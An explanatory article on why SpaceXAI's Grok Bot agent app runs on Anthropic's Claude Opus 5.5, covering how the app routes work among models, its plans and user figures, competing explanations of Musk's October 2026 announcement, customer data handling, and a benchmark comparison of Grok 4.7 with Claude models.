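# Why SpaceXAI's Grok Bot runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5

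## Grok Bot and the announcement of October 2026

Grok Bot is an app for handing office work to AI agents, which are programs that carry out jobs in many steps, unlike chatbots, which answer one message at a time. It comes from SpaceXAI, the artificial intelligence division of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. SpaceXAI spends billions of dollars on its own AI, trains the Grok language models, and competes with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In October 2026, Musk announced that SpaceX would use the best model available for each task, regardless of who made it, and he listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first. Grok Bot would therefore send customers' work to a competitor's model. Musk gave almost no explanation for the decision, and commentators suggested several reasons.

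### The companies

Musk launched xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. SpaceX took it over effective February 2, 2026, and xAI became the division SpaceXAI. As Constantin (2026) reported in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, in the same week that Musk announced the use of Claude, he also said the division would become SpaceXSI, and its newer web pages already carry that name.

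SpaceXAI uses the name "Grok" for both its chatbot and the models behind it, such as the recent Grok 4.7. Grok Bot is a separate product and does not have to run on a Grok model.

Much of Grok Bot's technology comes from Cursor, an AI tool for programmers that lets users choose among models from several companies. SpaceX bought Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion. In April, Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported on the background to the deal, citing unnamed sources. They said some SpaceX engineers had been slow to adopt Grok for technical work because rival tools did it better, and some xAI staff were writing code with Claude instead. If the sources were right, xAI staff were using Claude more than five months before Musk recommended it to customers.

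The purchase closed in mid-August. SpaceXSI (2026) gives August 14 as the day Cursor joined, in an account of its customer support operation. Grok Bot had gone on sale to subscribers of both companies three days earlier, so the two must have been working on it together before the deal closed. Cursor manages the app's choice of models, and the Bots work on computers in Cursor's cloud.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It offers Claude to the public as a chatbot and sells businesses access to its models for their own software. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, with a price cut, a few weeks before its planned stock market listing. Anthropic competes with SpaceX. It also rents data centre capacity from the company, as Osmonbekov noted in *Grok Bot is growing fast* (2026).

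### What a Bot does

Grok Bot began as an internal prototype. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), teams across the company set up Bots for sales, marketing, office operations and bug fixes before the public could buy one. A customer creates a Bot by describing the job in a message, and can run several Bots at once.

SpaceXAI's product page, *Meet Grok Bot*, gives invoice checking as one example. Three invoices arrive from suppliers. A Bot named Invoice Bot posts a note about them in Slack, the workplace chat program, and asks a second Bot, AP Bot (for accounts payable), to compare them with the purchase orders, which list the items ordered and their prices. AP Bot reports that two invoices match and refers the third to a human colleague, Alex, who takes over.

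The Bots do this on a cloud computer, meaning one in a data centre. The product's documentation, Cursor's *Grok Bot*, describes it as having a web browser, a file system and a terminal for typed commands. The customer signs in there to the email account and the accounting program so that the Bot can open both. If a program offers a plugin, a ready-made connection between two pieces of software, the Bot uses it. Otherwise it operates the website through the browser, clicking and typing as a person would. It stops and asks when a step needs approval or a site requires a human. The customer can close the laptop while the Bot works, because none of the work runs on it.

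Afterwards the Bot stores information that may be useful next time, such as summaries of past work, the customer's preferences, or the fact that a client only signs annual contracts. A customer can also demonstrate a task once and have the Bot save the steps and repeat them on a schedule. Cursor advises against relying on stored memory for important decisions and recommends having the Bot check the original source.

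According to Cursor, all of a customer's Bots share one computer, each with its own screen, although SpaceXAI advertises a computer for every Bot. Every Bot the customer runs can therefore access any file or login on that computer, including accounting logins. Different customers have separate computers.

SpaceXAI uses Bots in its own customer support. At first they could write only internal notes, and a person had to approve every change. In its advertising, the company says that its support tickets rose by 175 percent without any new hires, and that some tickets cost as little as 20 to 30 cents to resolve, compared with the $1 to $4 it says older AI support tools charge.

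### The model behind the app

The customer cannot tell from the invoice job which language model is doing the work. The model an app runs on is its *back-end model*, and the app can have any name. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The model needs a harness because a language model by itself only takes in text or images and produces text, so it cannot click on anything.

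The harness and the model work in a loop. The harness sends the model the instructions for the job and a picture of the screen. The model returns an action, such as opening the first attachment. The harness performs the click and sends back a picture of the new screen, and the loop repeats until the model signals that the job is finished. If Cursor replaced the model halfway through, the customer would still see the same Bot with the same files, but it might do the bookkeeping better or worse.

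When the model belongs to another company, the harness calls it through a paid interface called an *API*. The supplier charges for every *token*, a word or part of a word, that the model reads or writes. Agents use many tokens because the model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness has to resend the record of the job at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to that record, the model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step and 30,000 at the thirtieth, for a total of 465,000 over all 30 steps. Suppliers usually discount text that the model has just processed, but a long job still costs far more than a question to a chatbot.

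*Routing* means automatically choosing which model handles a request, and it can happen without the customer noticing. A routing system might send a logo request to an image model, a one-line question to a small, cheap language model, and a contract analysis to a large, expensive one.

### Plans and users

Grok Bot has no free version, apart from trials. SpaceXAI launched it as a public beta on August 11 on only three plans, which eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* (2026) lists as SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium. SuperGrok is the paid subscription to the Grok chatbot, and Heavy is its top tier. Ten days later, in *Grok Bot is now included with more plans* (2026), SpaceXAI added SuperGrok Plus, Cursor Pro+ and the rest of the Cursor Teams plans. By early September, every SuperGrok plan and every paid individual Cursor plan included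 Grok Bot.

Since October 12, new customers have also been able to get Grok Bot by subscribing to X, Musk's social network (IT之家, *连续16天增长创纪录*, 2026). The three levels cost $30, $100 and $200 a month, and each includes a weekly allowance of work. SpaceXAI bills anything beyond the allowance by the cost of the tokens. The $200 level allows twelve times as much work as the $30 level, or nearly twice as much per dollar. The app left beta on November 2, when SpaceXAI published *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026), and large companies can now buy it too. In *SpaceXAI Grok Bot availability just keeps growing*, Parvez (2026) called the resulting plans a "jumble".

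Most of the figures on Grok Bot's use come from SpaceX. At an event in London, the company said the product had about 418,000 weekly users by mid-September, 14 percent more than the week before, according to the Emirati newspaper الإمارات اليوم in *وكيل الذكاء الاصطناعي «جروك بوت» يتجاوز 400 ألف مستخدم* (2026). Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, told financial analysts on October 20 that Grok Bot had reached 800,000 paid weekly users earlier that month, double the September number, and that businesses were the fastest-growing group. The two figures are roughly consistent, although only Shotwell specified paying users.

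Outside estimates, including those from the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb, count daily users instead. IT之家 gives fewer than 100,000 at the beginning of September, about 155,000 on September 20 and more than 600,000 on October 26. The October rise can't be credited to Claude on the basis of these dates. By Shotwell's count, the weekly number had already doubled by around the time of Musk's announcement, and five days after the announcement, X subscriptions put the app in front of many more buyers. Grok Bot is still smaller than Muse, the agent Meta launched on September 8, which Osmonbekov reported had attracted 10 million users by late October.

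### Musk's post

Musk announced on X that SpaceX "will use the best back end model for any given task". He named Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, and also mentioned "other leading APIs". His standard for choosing was "Whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome". Midjourney makes images and Suno makes music, so Claude is the only language model of the three and the only direct substitute for a model such as Grok 4.7.

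The post went up at 06:46 UTC on Wednesday, October 7, which was 11:46 p.m. on October 6 in California. The time comes from the post's ID number, in which X encodes the time of posting.

The words Constantin quotes are about SpaceX and do not mention Grok Bot, but the press took them to be about Grok Bot. IT之家's *马斯克：Grok Bot不再只认自家模型，择优选用Claude等最佳AI* (2026) has Grok Bot in the headline, and Miranda (2026), in *Elon Musk dobla las manos* (roughly, "Elon Musk gives in"), also treated the post as news about the app. That reading is very probably correct, since Grok Bot is the SpaceX product that carries out tasks for customers, and Cursor's help pages describe this kind of routing in it.

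Musk gave no starting date. His words "going forward" and "will" refer to the future, while some coverage described the change as current. The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Bot and Claude* (2026), from a machine-run site that checks news reports against their sources, rates five of thirteen headlines on the story as stretched and one as unsupported. It also notes that Cursor's help article on the routing is undated and that the product's changelog doesn't mention it. A machine-run site is weak evidence, but readers can check the main point by comparing the headlines with Musk's wording. Musk also didn't say which models Grok Bot had used until then, though Constantin and IT之家 both wrote as though it had run only on SpaceX's own.

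Musk did not say which tasks would go to which model, either. The widespread idea that Claude handles the reasoning and coding comes from press reports and remarks by SpaceXAI's staff. *머스크 그록 봇, 모든 봇을 경쟁사 클로드 오푸스 5.5로 구동…미드저니·Suno도 거명* (송, 2026) reports that the staff went further than Musk and said that all Bots run on Opus 5.5. Musk's quoted remarks also don't mention sending simple questions to small models and complex ones to large models, a common way to save money with routing.

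SpaceXAI did not say in the announcement what it would pay Anthropic, or whether a customer's weekly allowance would run out sooner with Claude doing the work. As 송 pointed out, the company also had not disclosed the terms for handling customer data. This omission is more awkward because a Bot can have access to a customer's email and accounts, and whatever the harness sends to an outside model leaves SpaceXAI's own systems. On its product page, SpaceXAI promises encryption and a way to opt out of having data used for training, but it names no outside model supplier.

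The day before, users had reported trouble reaching Grok on the web and on their phones, and SpaceXAI gave no official cause. Constantin mentioned the two events together but offered no evidence that one led to the other. Musk gave only one reason, the best outcome for the customer, and did not say whether the Grok models had fallen short of that, or at what kind of work.

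## Four explanations of the move

Musk said he wanted the best outcome for customers. Journalists and analysts have suggested three other explanations: that SpaceXAI conceded Claude is better than its own models, that it is becoming an aggregator that resells other companies' models, or that SpaceX now cares more about renting out computing power than about building models. They had little evidence for these. On October 8, 송 noted that the public evidence consisted of posts by Musk and one member of the Grok Bot team. Constantin's report on the announcement included no comment from Anthropic.

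### Musk's account: the best result for the user

Musk's first post gave only a general rule, but he added to it in a follow-up. In the Spanish text that Miranda quotes, he names Grok Bot, which settles which product he meant, and says that simple questions go to small, fast models and complex questions to large ones. The Stochastic Parrot points out that the follow-up names no supplier.

This policy is easy to justify. A customer who sets a Bot to check invoices wants them checked correctly and has little reason to care who trained the model. AI companies also overtake one another every few months, so an app tied to one company's models will sometimes be worse than it could be. And according to the technology site tbreak, which 송 summarises, SpaceXAI has no music model. Suno therefore lets Bots do something they could not do before. The case for Midjourney is less clear because SpaceXAI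 has its own image generator, Grok Imagine.

According to 华尔街见闻's *Grok Bot 免费开放 Opus 5.5 直连* (roughly, "Grok Bot opens up direct access to Opus 5.5 for free"), a SpaceXAI product lead named Akshaya said that the company had used Opus 5.5 internally for some time, with amazing results. By Akshaya's account, a Bot wrote a full specification within seconds after Akshaya mentioned a possible feature to it on a customer call. A cloud agent, a separate agent that a Bot starts for part of a job, then built the feature and had the code ready to add to the product. Akshaya has a product to sell, and the account doesn't compare Opus 5.5 with Grok 4.7.

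For Musk's account to be the whole explanation, SpaceXAI would have to compare models on the jobs customers give their Bots, go back to a Grok model whenever one did better, and put the customer's result ahead of its own costs. Remarks by Lauren, the Grok Bot team member, fit this only partly. Lauren said that all Bots run on Opus 5.5, while the cloud agents they start can use any model Cursor offers. SpaceXAI may have found that Opus 5.5 is the best model for running Bots in general, but Musk's words "any given task" suggest that the model would vary by task.

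### A concession on quality

Miranda's headline described Musk as giving in, and the London newspaper City AM described him as turning to a rival. Part of Miranda's point is that Musk's own product would now depend on Claude, which he had called misanthropic and evil a few months earlier.

The argument from SpaceXAI's conduct is stronger. The company had good reasons to stay with a Grok model. It already owned one, and using it would have avoided paying a competitor and sending that competitor customers' data. According to tbreak, SpaceXAI had also trained Grok 4.7 to understand Grok Bot's harness. If the company still preferred Claude, the difference in quality was probably large enough for its staff to notice.

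Musk had already praised Anthropic's models in July. *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) quotes him as saying that he "was clearly wrong" and that no company had released a model as good as "Mythos/Fable", Anthropic models that rank above its Opus family. Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026) reported that in the same week he called the new Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model", only faster and cheaper. He thus conceded that Anthropic had the best model but claimed to match the family that includes Opus 5.5, and he expected to overtake Anthropic's largest models soon. When SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 in September, it described the model as comparable to the leading ones in coding and office work, according to the news site Daily Beirut, which 송 also summarises.

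By November Musk sounded less confident. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that he had told SpaceX's staff the company was falling behind in AI. He said this weeks after the announcement about Claude, and he was talking about the company's AI in general.

This explanation requires that Grok 4.7 be worse than Opus 5.5 at the work Bots do, and that SpaceXAI switched for that reason. SpaceXAI could have had other reasons, such as having too few free chips to run a Grok model for a fast-growing app. It would also concede less by giving Claude only the hardest jobs than by running every Bot on it. The website Android Headlines assigned "heavy reasoning and coding" to Claude, but The Stochastic Parrot did not find that division in any of the documents it checked, and Miranda offered reasoning and coding only as an example.

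### Reselling other companies' models

Daily Beirut thought Grok Bot had become a model router. Miranda similarly described it as a front end for other companies' AI. On this view, SpaceXAI makes its money from its relationship with customers and buys models as components.

There is a good business argument for this. A customer who moved to another app would lose everything a Bot had stored, so the company that runs the app can keep its customers while it looks for better or cheaper models. SpaceX had also just gained experience in this business by buying Cursor.

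An article by the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan, republished by 华尔街见闻, focused on cost. Subscribers don't pay Anthropic for each request, so SpaceXAI has to. One commenter in the article said that Opus 5.5 costs far more to use than SpaceXAI's own models, so the subsidy grows with every job. Unnamed people in the industry saw the move as an aggressive early push to win users. They expected that SpaceXAI might offer fewer models once many users had joined and the costs had mounted.

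The article reads like an advertisement and urges readers to get in while they can. It also misleads them about free access, because Grok Bot has no free version. Its forecast about costs looks more accurate. IBTimes UK's *Grok Bot Users Say Limits Hit 100% Overnight* (2026) reports that by early November Musk was calling Grok Bot's costs "unsustainably high", while subscribers complained that their weekly allowances had run out or changed overnight. Musk did not make clear whether new limits, a change in accounting or a display error had caused the problem, so the episode can't be attributed to Claude's price.

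As a reseller, SpaceXAI can lose money on each customer for a while, but subscriptions and extra charges must eventually cover what it pays its suppliers. Customers must also want the app itself, since anyone who only wants Claude can get it from Anthropic. And Anthropic must be willing to keep supplying a competitor.

### Renting out computing power

Daily Beirut also suggested that SpaceX might be moving away from the race to build the best model and towards supplying infrastructure to other AI companies. It cited Anthropic's contract for Colossus, SpaceX's data centre complex, and Musk's confirmation that the startup Reflection AI had trained its new open model there.

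The fullest versions of this argument date from May, when SpaceX agreed to rent computing power to Anthropic, so they were not about Grok Bot. "The race to model development might already be over," Tejas Dessai of the investment firm Global X said in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026). Dessai saw more opportunity left in infrastructure and thought Musk might turn to uses such as robotics and self-driving. Jennifer Pruitt, a portfolio manager at Liberty Street, agreed that the competition was also about computing and power. Her firm has invested in SpaceX, so it would benefit if she is right. Al Majalla's *From Claude to Colossus* argued most directly that Musk can profit from the race to run everyone else's models even if he doesn't build the smartest one.

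SpaceX can use an advanced chip to train a Grok model, run one for customers, or earn rent. If rent brings in the most, it may make sense to rent the chip to Anthropic and buy Claude for the app. SpaceXAI then becomes both Anthropic's supplier and its customer, as tbreak observed. Anthropic could even process a Bot's request on a chip in SpaceX's own building.

Some reporting suggests that SpaceX was making the best of a mistake. In Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook said that Colossus 1, the first of the data centres, had capacity "that Grok's user base never grew into". *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. By this account, SpaceX rented out a building that it could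 not use well for its own models.

Whatever the original reason, SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting out computing power, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. In the New York Times account that Faisal relays, Musk told staff that what each chip earns matters more than its benchmark scores. But he also warned that companies unable to cover the cost of their chips could go bankrupt or end up renting out their computing power, which makes renting sound like a defeat. He reportedly renamed the AI engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete" (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026)), which sounds more like a taunt than a strategy.

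If SpaceX is leaving the competition over models, it should be cutting back its own work on them, and there is some sign of this. SpaceX laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, according to The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. But 钛媒体's *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工* (2026), a short item on the same layoffs, adds that the company was moving resources into AI coding tools and Grok Bot. Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, had argued in July that SpaceXAI "isn't just renting out its cloud capacity", citing Grok 4.5 and a tool for building telephone agents. The release of Grok 4.7 two months later supports his view. SpaceX seems to be narrowing its AI work rather than abandoning it. Rental income alone also can't explain why the company sells an office app.

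### Which explanations fit together

Musk's account and the concession on quality largely describe the same decision, because if Claude gives the best result on a task, Grok 4.7 does not. Musk can avoid that conclusion for music, where SpaceXAI has no model to compare, and he could soften it by showing that Grok models still give the best results on many other tasks.

A company can also start reselling other companies' models as a concession that its own has fallen behind. If its app is still growing, it can keep the app and buy a better model from another company. But a company with an excellent model might also resell others, because some customers want a choice. Cursor's long list of models is therefore weak evidence about the quality of Grok.

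The name Musk reportedly gave the group chat combines the concession with the rental business, implying that SpaceX sells computing power because its models can't compete. SpaceX could also combine renting with reselling by owning the chips and the customer relationship and leaving the model to Anthropic. *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026) called it paradoxical that Musk's AI businesses earn so much from the competitors they want to beat. It is less of a paradox if SpaceX no longer needs the best model to make money, though Musk's remarks to staff suggest that he still wants one.

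Musk's account conflicts with Xinzhiyuan's forecast. If SpaceXAI stops using Claude for some jobs because it costs too much, customers with those jobs no longer get the model most likely to give the best outcome. A policy of earning as much as possible from each chip could produce the same conflict.

### The facts in dispute

The most basic disagreement is over how much of the work Claude does. If Lauren's description is accurate, Claude runs every Bot, and both the concession and the bill are large. If SpaceXAI chooses a model for each task, Claude might handle only a small share of the requests, and Musk's account would be nearly complete.

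It also matters whether Grok models are weaker at this particular work. A model can write excellent code and still make mistakes with an accounting program. If Grok 4.7 were about as good as Opus 5.5 at running a Bot, the concession would matter much less, and a shortage of chips or a plan to win users would become a more plausible explanation.

The two business explanations depend on different sources of profit. A reseller profits when its customers pay more than its suppliers charge. Renting out chips is worthwhile for SpaceX if Anthropic pays more for them than SpaceX could earn by using them itself. The two profits are only loosely connected, because Anthropic pays for capacity by the month and one more request from a Bot doesn't necessarily raise the rent.

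It is also uncertain whether Anthropic will keep supplying Claude. In January it cut off xAI staff who were using Claude through Cursor, Storyboard18 reported. Tony Wu, an xAI cofounder, told colleagues that productivity would suffer but that the loss "really forces us to develop our own coding products and models". Losing Claude now would affect paying customers as well as staff. If Anthropic could easily withdraw Claude, SpaceXAI would need to keep a Grok model good enough to replace it, however much it might earn by renting out its chips. But a cutoff could also hurt Anthropic, which runs Claude partly on SpaceX's computers.

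## How much of Grok Bot's work Claude does

Musk said Grok Bot chooses a model for each task, while Lauren said all Bots run on Opus 5.5. Customers' usage records and the product's documentation help show how far each was right. Claude was already doing some of the Bots' work before Musk's announcement, and in October it was probably the main model running them. By mid-November SpaceXAI was describing Claude only as one of the models a Bot might use. Neither Musk, Lauren nor the company's documentation gave a figure for Claude's share of the work.

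### Claude before the announcement

Around September 1, five weeks before Musk's post, some customers noticed Claude in their usage records. One of them, zayadur, complained in the forum thread *Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool* (2026) that a Bot was using up credits meant for Cursor. The records listed two models that zayadur had not chosen, Grok 4.6 ("cursor-grok-4.6-high-fast") and Claude Opus 5 ("claude-opus-5-thinking-low"), an earlier model than Opus 5.5. Usage switched back and forth between the two while a Bot was working. Another customer reported 52 million Claude Opus tokens after using 38 percent of a weekly allowance, but gave no figure for Grok, so Claude's share cannot be calculated.

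A Cursor employee replied that Grok Bot picks these models on its servers, so they appear in the records of people who never selected them. The employee first blamed the missing credits on customers exceeding their weekly allowance and later admitted that this was wrong in zayadur's case, but did not retract the statement about the models. Since zayadur had started no cloud agents, Claude was probably running either the Bot or its subagents, the helpers that a Bot starts within Grok Bot.

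Another forum thread, *Custom model usage keeps rising when exclusively using Grok or Composer*, is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In it, snowmead asked why the allowance for other companies' models kept shrinking even with those models switched off in Cursor. Cursor replied that Grok Bot was one of the main causes. That may only mean that Cursor counts all of Grok Bot's usage against that allowance, whichever model it uses.

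The September records show that SpaceXAI was using Claude in Grok Bot within about three weeks of launching the app. Constantin and IT之家 were therefore wrong to write as though it had run only on SpaceX's own models until October. Musk's announcement may have marked a newer version of Claude or a larger role for it, but it did not introduce Claude to Grok Bot.

### The main model or one of several

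Lauren's post is the strongest evidence that Claude is the main model. 송 took it to mean that Claude had become the basic engine of every Bot, not just a model used for occasional tasks. According to tbreak, the news site 9to5Mac reported only that Grok Bot could use Opus 5.5 from October 7. Lauren works on the product and ought to know what runs it, and Akshaya's account of using Opus 5.5 inside the company makes the post more plausible. But the post was short, and the product's models change.

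SpaceXAI has since given a fuller answer on the old xAI website, where it keeps Grok Bot's documentation. In xAI's *Frequently asked questions*, updated on November 12, it says Grok Bot uses the model "most likely to deliver the best outcome" for each task, which is nearly Musk's wording. The model can be SpaceXAI's or another company's, and the choice can differ from one request to the next. SpaceXAI added this answer after launch, since an earlier xAI FAQ had no question about models.

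Opus 5.5 is the only model SpaceXAI names in the answer, where it assures customers that routing a task to Opus 5.5 doesn't change their price per token. The company would have little reason to mention the model if Bots rarely used it, but it also wouldn't need to talk about routing tasks to Opus 5.5 if every task went there anyway.

Lauren's remark and the FAQ are compatible if Opus 5.5 runs the Bot by reading the request, deciding what to do, and passing parts of the job to other models, such as Midjourney for a logo. This is the simplest reading, because Lauren also distinguished between the Bots and the cloud agents they start. Alternatively, SpaceXAI could have moved some work back to Grok models after October 7, or worded the FAQ answer broadly so that it can change models without rewriting the page.

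Claude's share also depends on whether one counts requests or tokens. Suppose a customer asks nine short questions, with a small model reading 1,000 tokens for each, and then sets one thirty-step job for which Claude reads 465,000. Claude has handled one request in ten but read 98 percent of the tokens. If Grok Bot follows Musk's rule about simple and complex questions, Claude could handle a minority of requests and still read most of the tokens.

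### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer asks a Bot to check a month's invoices and write a small program to repeat the check in future. The app sends the message to Cursor's servers, according to the diagram in xAI's *Grok Bot security*, updated on November 23. The servers apply any rules the customer's employer set, and Cursor selects a model.

SpaceXAI documents these steps but not how Cursor predicts which model will do best. Cursor could use a small model to sort the requests, or fixed rules written by its staff. It is also unclear whether Cursor chooses once for the whole job or again at each step. In the September records, usage moved between Claude and Grok during long jobs, which suggests either that the model can change partway through or that a Bot and its subagents can run on different models.

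Cursor then sends the prompt to the model's provider, presumably Anthropic for Opus 5.5, though the security page refers only to "model providers". The model plans the work and goes through the invoices in its loop with the harness.

A feature called Auto Review uses a separate model to check risky actions before they happen. That model can allow an action, block it or ask the customer. SpaceXAI calls the model independent but does not name it. Even if Opus 5.5 runs every Bot, a different model may be approving Opus 5.5's risky actions.

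For the second part of the job, the Bot can write the program itself or start a cloud agent to write it. Colin, answering for Cursor in *Query about Grok Bot Cursor Agent Usage and Model Selection*, explained that the agent runs in the customer's own Cursor account and uses the default model from the customer's cloud agent settings unless the customer tells the Bot to use another. Cursor offers Grok 4.7, Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, among others. Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise* explains that a company can also stop its employees' Bots from starting cloud agents.

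If the chosen model fails to respond, Cursor may switch to a backup, but the evidence for this is weak. In an earlier version of xAI's *Grok Bot security*, SpaceXAI told customers that usage records showed the model behind each request, "including failovers" (switches to a backup). The November version omits that phrase, and neither version names the backup for Claude. It could be a Grok model, which would be a sensible choice because no outside supplier could withdraw it, but this is an inference.

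### Where "reasoning and coding" comes from

None of these documents supports Android Headlines' claim that Claude handles the "heavy reasoning and coding". 송 similarly said that Claude handles text and reasoning. Journalists probably inferred Claude's role by contrast with Midjourney and Suno, whose roles are obvious.

The claim about reasoning is partly right. If Opus 5.5 runs all the Bots, it does their reasoning, but it also handles their small talk and decides where they click.

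The claim is weaker for coding. In Akshaya's story, a cloud agent built the new feature, and Cursor's documentation describes Bots handing coding tasks to cloud agents, whose model depends on the customer's settings. Cursor calls Grok 4.7 its flagship, built for "the hardest, longest-running tasks", and says Claude Opus handles complex work well. A customer who follows Cursor's advice could easily end up with Claude running the Bot and Grok writing the code.

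However, a customer in the September thread noticed some entries for Opus 5 at a "high" setting and thought they had appeared after a request for help with a coding project. Grok Bot may therefore have been using Claude at a higher setting for code, but this is one person's recollection about an older model.

### What customers can see and control

The Bot has no menu for choosing a model, and SpaceXAI says in the FAQ that customers can't have their requests sent to a particular model or kept away from one. Someone who objects to Claude can avoid it for cloud agents but not for the Bot. Switching Claude off in Cursor doesn't help. Cursor told snowmead that the setting changes only the menu in Cursor's code editor.

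Companies have lost some control over which models Grok Bot uses since the product's early months. A company that uses Cursor can draw up an allowlist of the models its employees may use. An earlier version of SpaceXAI's security page said that Grok Bot followed this list by default but did not guarantee it, and an earlier xAI security FAQ carried the same warning. By November 12, xAI's *Grok Bot security FAQ* said instead that Grok Bot does not follow the list, and Cursor's *Grok Bot security FAQ* says the same. Employees' work can therefore go to Claude even if their company has left Anthropic off its list. Companies with an allowlist see a notice about this when they turn Grok Bot on, and SpaceXAI tells those whose contracts restrict outside suppliers to contact Cursor.

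The Stochastic Parrot found that in October, Cursor's help article said customers could not see which model had answered, while SpaceXAI's security page said that usage records showed it. Records from September show that at least some customers could see the model then. SpaceXAI has since changed the security page to match the help article, and the records now show only "Grok Bot usage".

Customers' bills could once also reveal a switch to a more expensive model, because SpaceXAI's earlier security page tied the charge for a request to the model that handled it. The FAQ now promises that using Opus 5.5 does not change the price per token, so the bill would no longer reveal that switch. Customers can no longer easily repeat what zayadur did, so a reliable figure for Claude's share would now have to come from the companies.

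### What customer data may reach Anthropic

A model can work only on what the harness sends it. If Opus 5.5 is running the Bot, the data it receives for the invoice job includes the customer's message, the contents of the invoices, screenshots and any results from connected apps. 송 reported that people replying to Musk's post asked how the company would handle their conversations and how they could opt out, and that Musk offered no real explanation.

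Grok Bot doesn't send everything to the model. xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* says that Grok Bot can fill in a password from Vault, its store of saved logins, without passing it to the model. Cursor also keeps the digital keys to connected apps on its own servers. Saved payment cards get less protection. In Grok Bot app chats, a Bot can read a saved card's number and security code to type them at a checkout. If Claude is running the Bot, Claude presumably receives them too. SpaceXAI suggests that customers who want to approve every payment should not save a card.

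SpaceXAI relies on Cursor's existing agreements with its suppliers, under which the suppliers do not keep prompts or answers, except that they may scan the data for abuse and safety checks and store whatever their systems flag for investigation. The security page ties this protection to Privacy Mode, a Cursor setting, in one place but states it without any condition in another, so it is unclear whether customers must do anything to get it.

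Whether Grok Bot data can be used for training depends on Privacy Mode. When it is on, neither Cursor nor any model supplier, including SpaceXAI, trains on a customer's Grok Bot data, as a Cursor employee confirmed in the forum thread *Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account*. If Cursor's servers can't verify the setting, they treat it as on. It is less clear what happens when customers leave it off. In an older Slack listing that names Anthropic among its model suppliers, Cursor promised never to store data for other companies' training, even with Privacy Mode off. But that listing is for Cursor's Slack app, so the promise may not extend to Grok Bot.

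These retention limits apply to the model suppliers. Cursor itself has to store data because the Bots need their files and history from one job to the next. Customers who use Legacy Privacy Mode, an older setting that forbids storage, can't use Grok Bot.

Large companies can screen model requests with inference hooks, a Cursor feature in beta. Cursor sends every request to the company's security server, which can refuse it before the model runs. A company could use this to keep a confidential contract from being sent to an outside model, but it couldn't make Grok Bot use a Grok model for that contract instead.

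### Changes since October

On November 12, SpaceXAI's documentation still named Opus 5.5 and no newer Claude model. The security page of November 23 names no particular model, and SpaceXAI warns there that the mix can change and that it doesn't guarantee a fixed set of suppliers. SpaceXAI could therefore move the Bots to another model without customers knowing. The changelog might not show the change, since in October The Stochastic Parrot found no entry for the routing Musk had announced.

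Grok 4.7 is the obvious candidate to take over from Claude. Cursor, which trained it jointly with SpaceXAI, says that teaching it to understand Grok Bot's harness made it better at conversation and general office work, which make up most of a Bot's work.

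## How Grok models compare with Claude Opus 5.5

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 on September 21, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 a day later. Two weeks after that, Musk named Opus 5.5 as the model for Grok Bot. Public tests suggest that Opus 5.5 was the better model by then, by a clear margin on long technical jobs but only slightly on office work, which is most of what Bots do. Grok 4.7 may even have been better at legal work. Choosing Opus 5.5 was a concession on quality, but a smaller one than the headlines about Musk giving in implied.

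### Musk's forecast and the release

Musk had expected Grok to be ahead by this point. In August, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported his prediction that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models". The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* reported that he acknowledged Anthropic might soon release better models, but said he would be surprised if any outperformed Grok 4.7 in real-world use.

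SpaceXAI built Grok 4.7 on a larger base model than Grok 4.6 and trained it for longer with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens what worked. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) says that the tasks favored problems that take many hours, and that the model became better at checking its own work. SpaceXAI also trained the model on Grok Bot's harness, which should have given it an advantage over Claude in the app.

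The company's own figures showed on the day of release that Musk's prediction was wrong. Grok 4.7 beat Grok 4.6 on all eight tests in the announcement, but Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model released a few weeks earlier, beat Grok 4.7 on five of them.

| Test | Work the model has to do | Grok 4.7 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA Briefcase v1.1 | Office jobs lasting several hours | 1,657 | 1,678 |
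| GDPval | Tasks from professions such as law, nursing and financial analysis | 1,695 | 1,735 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Jobs lasting several hours, using typed commands | 38.0% | 57.9% |
| CursorBench 4.0 | Longer coding tasks | 46.3% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Software engineering | 71.0% | 70.0% |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | Legal work | 19.6% | 6.7% |
| EEBench | Electrical engineering | 64.0% | 56.4% |
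| HealthBench Professional | Clinical reasoning | 56.7% | 62.1% |

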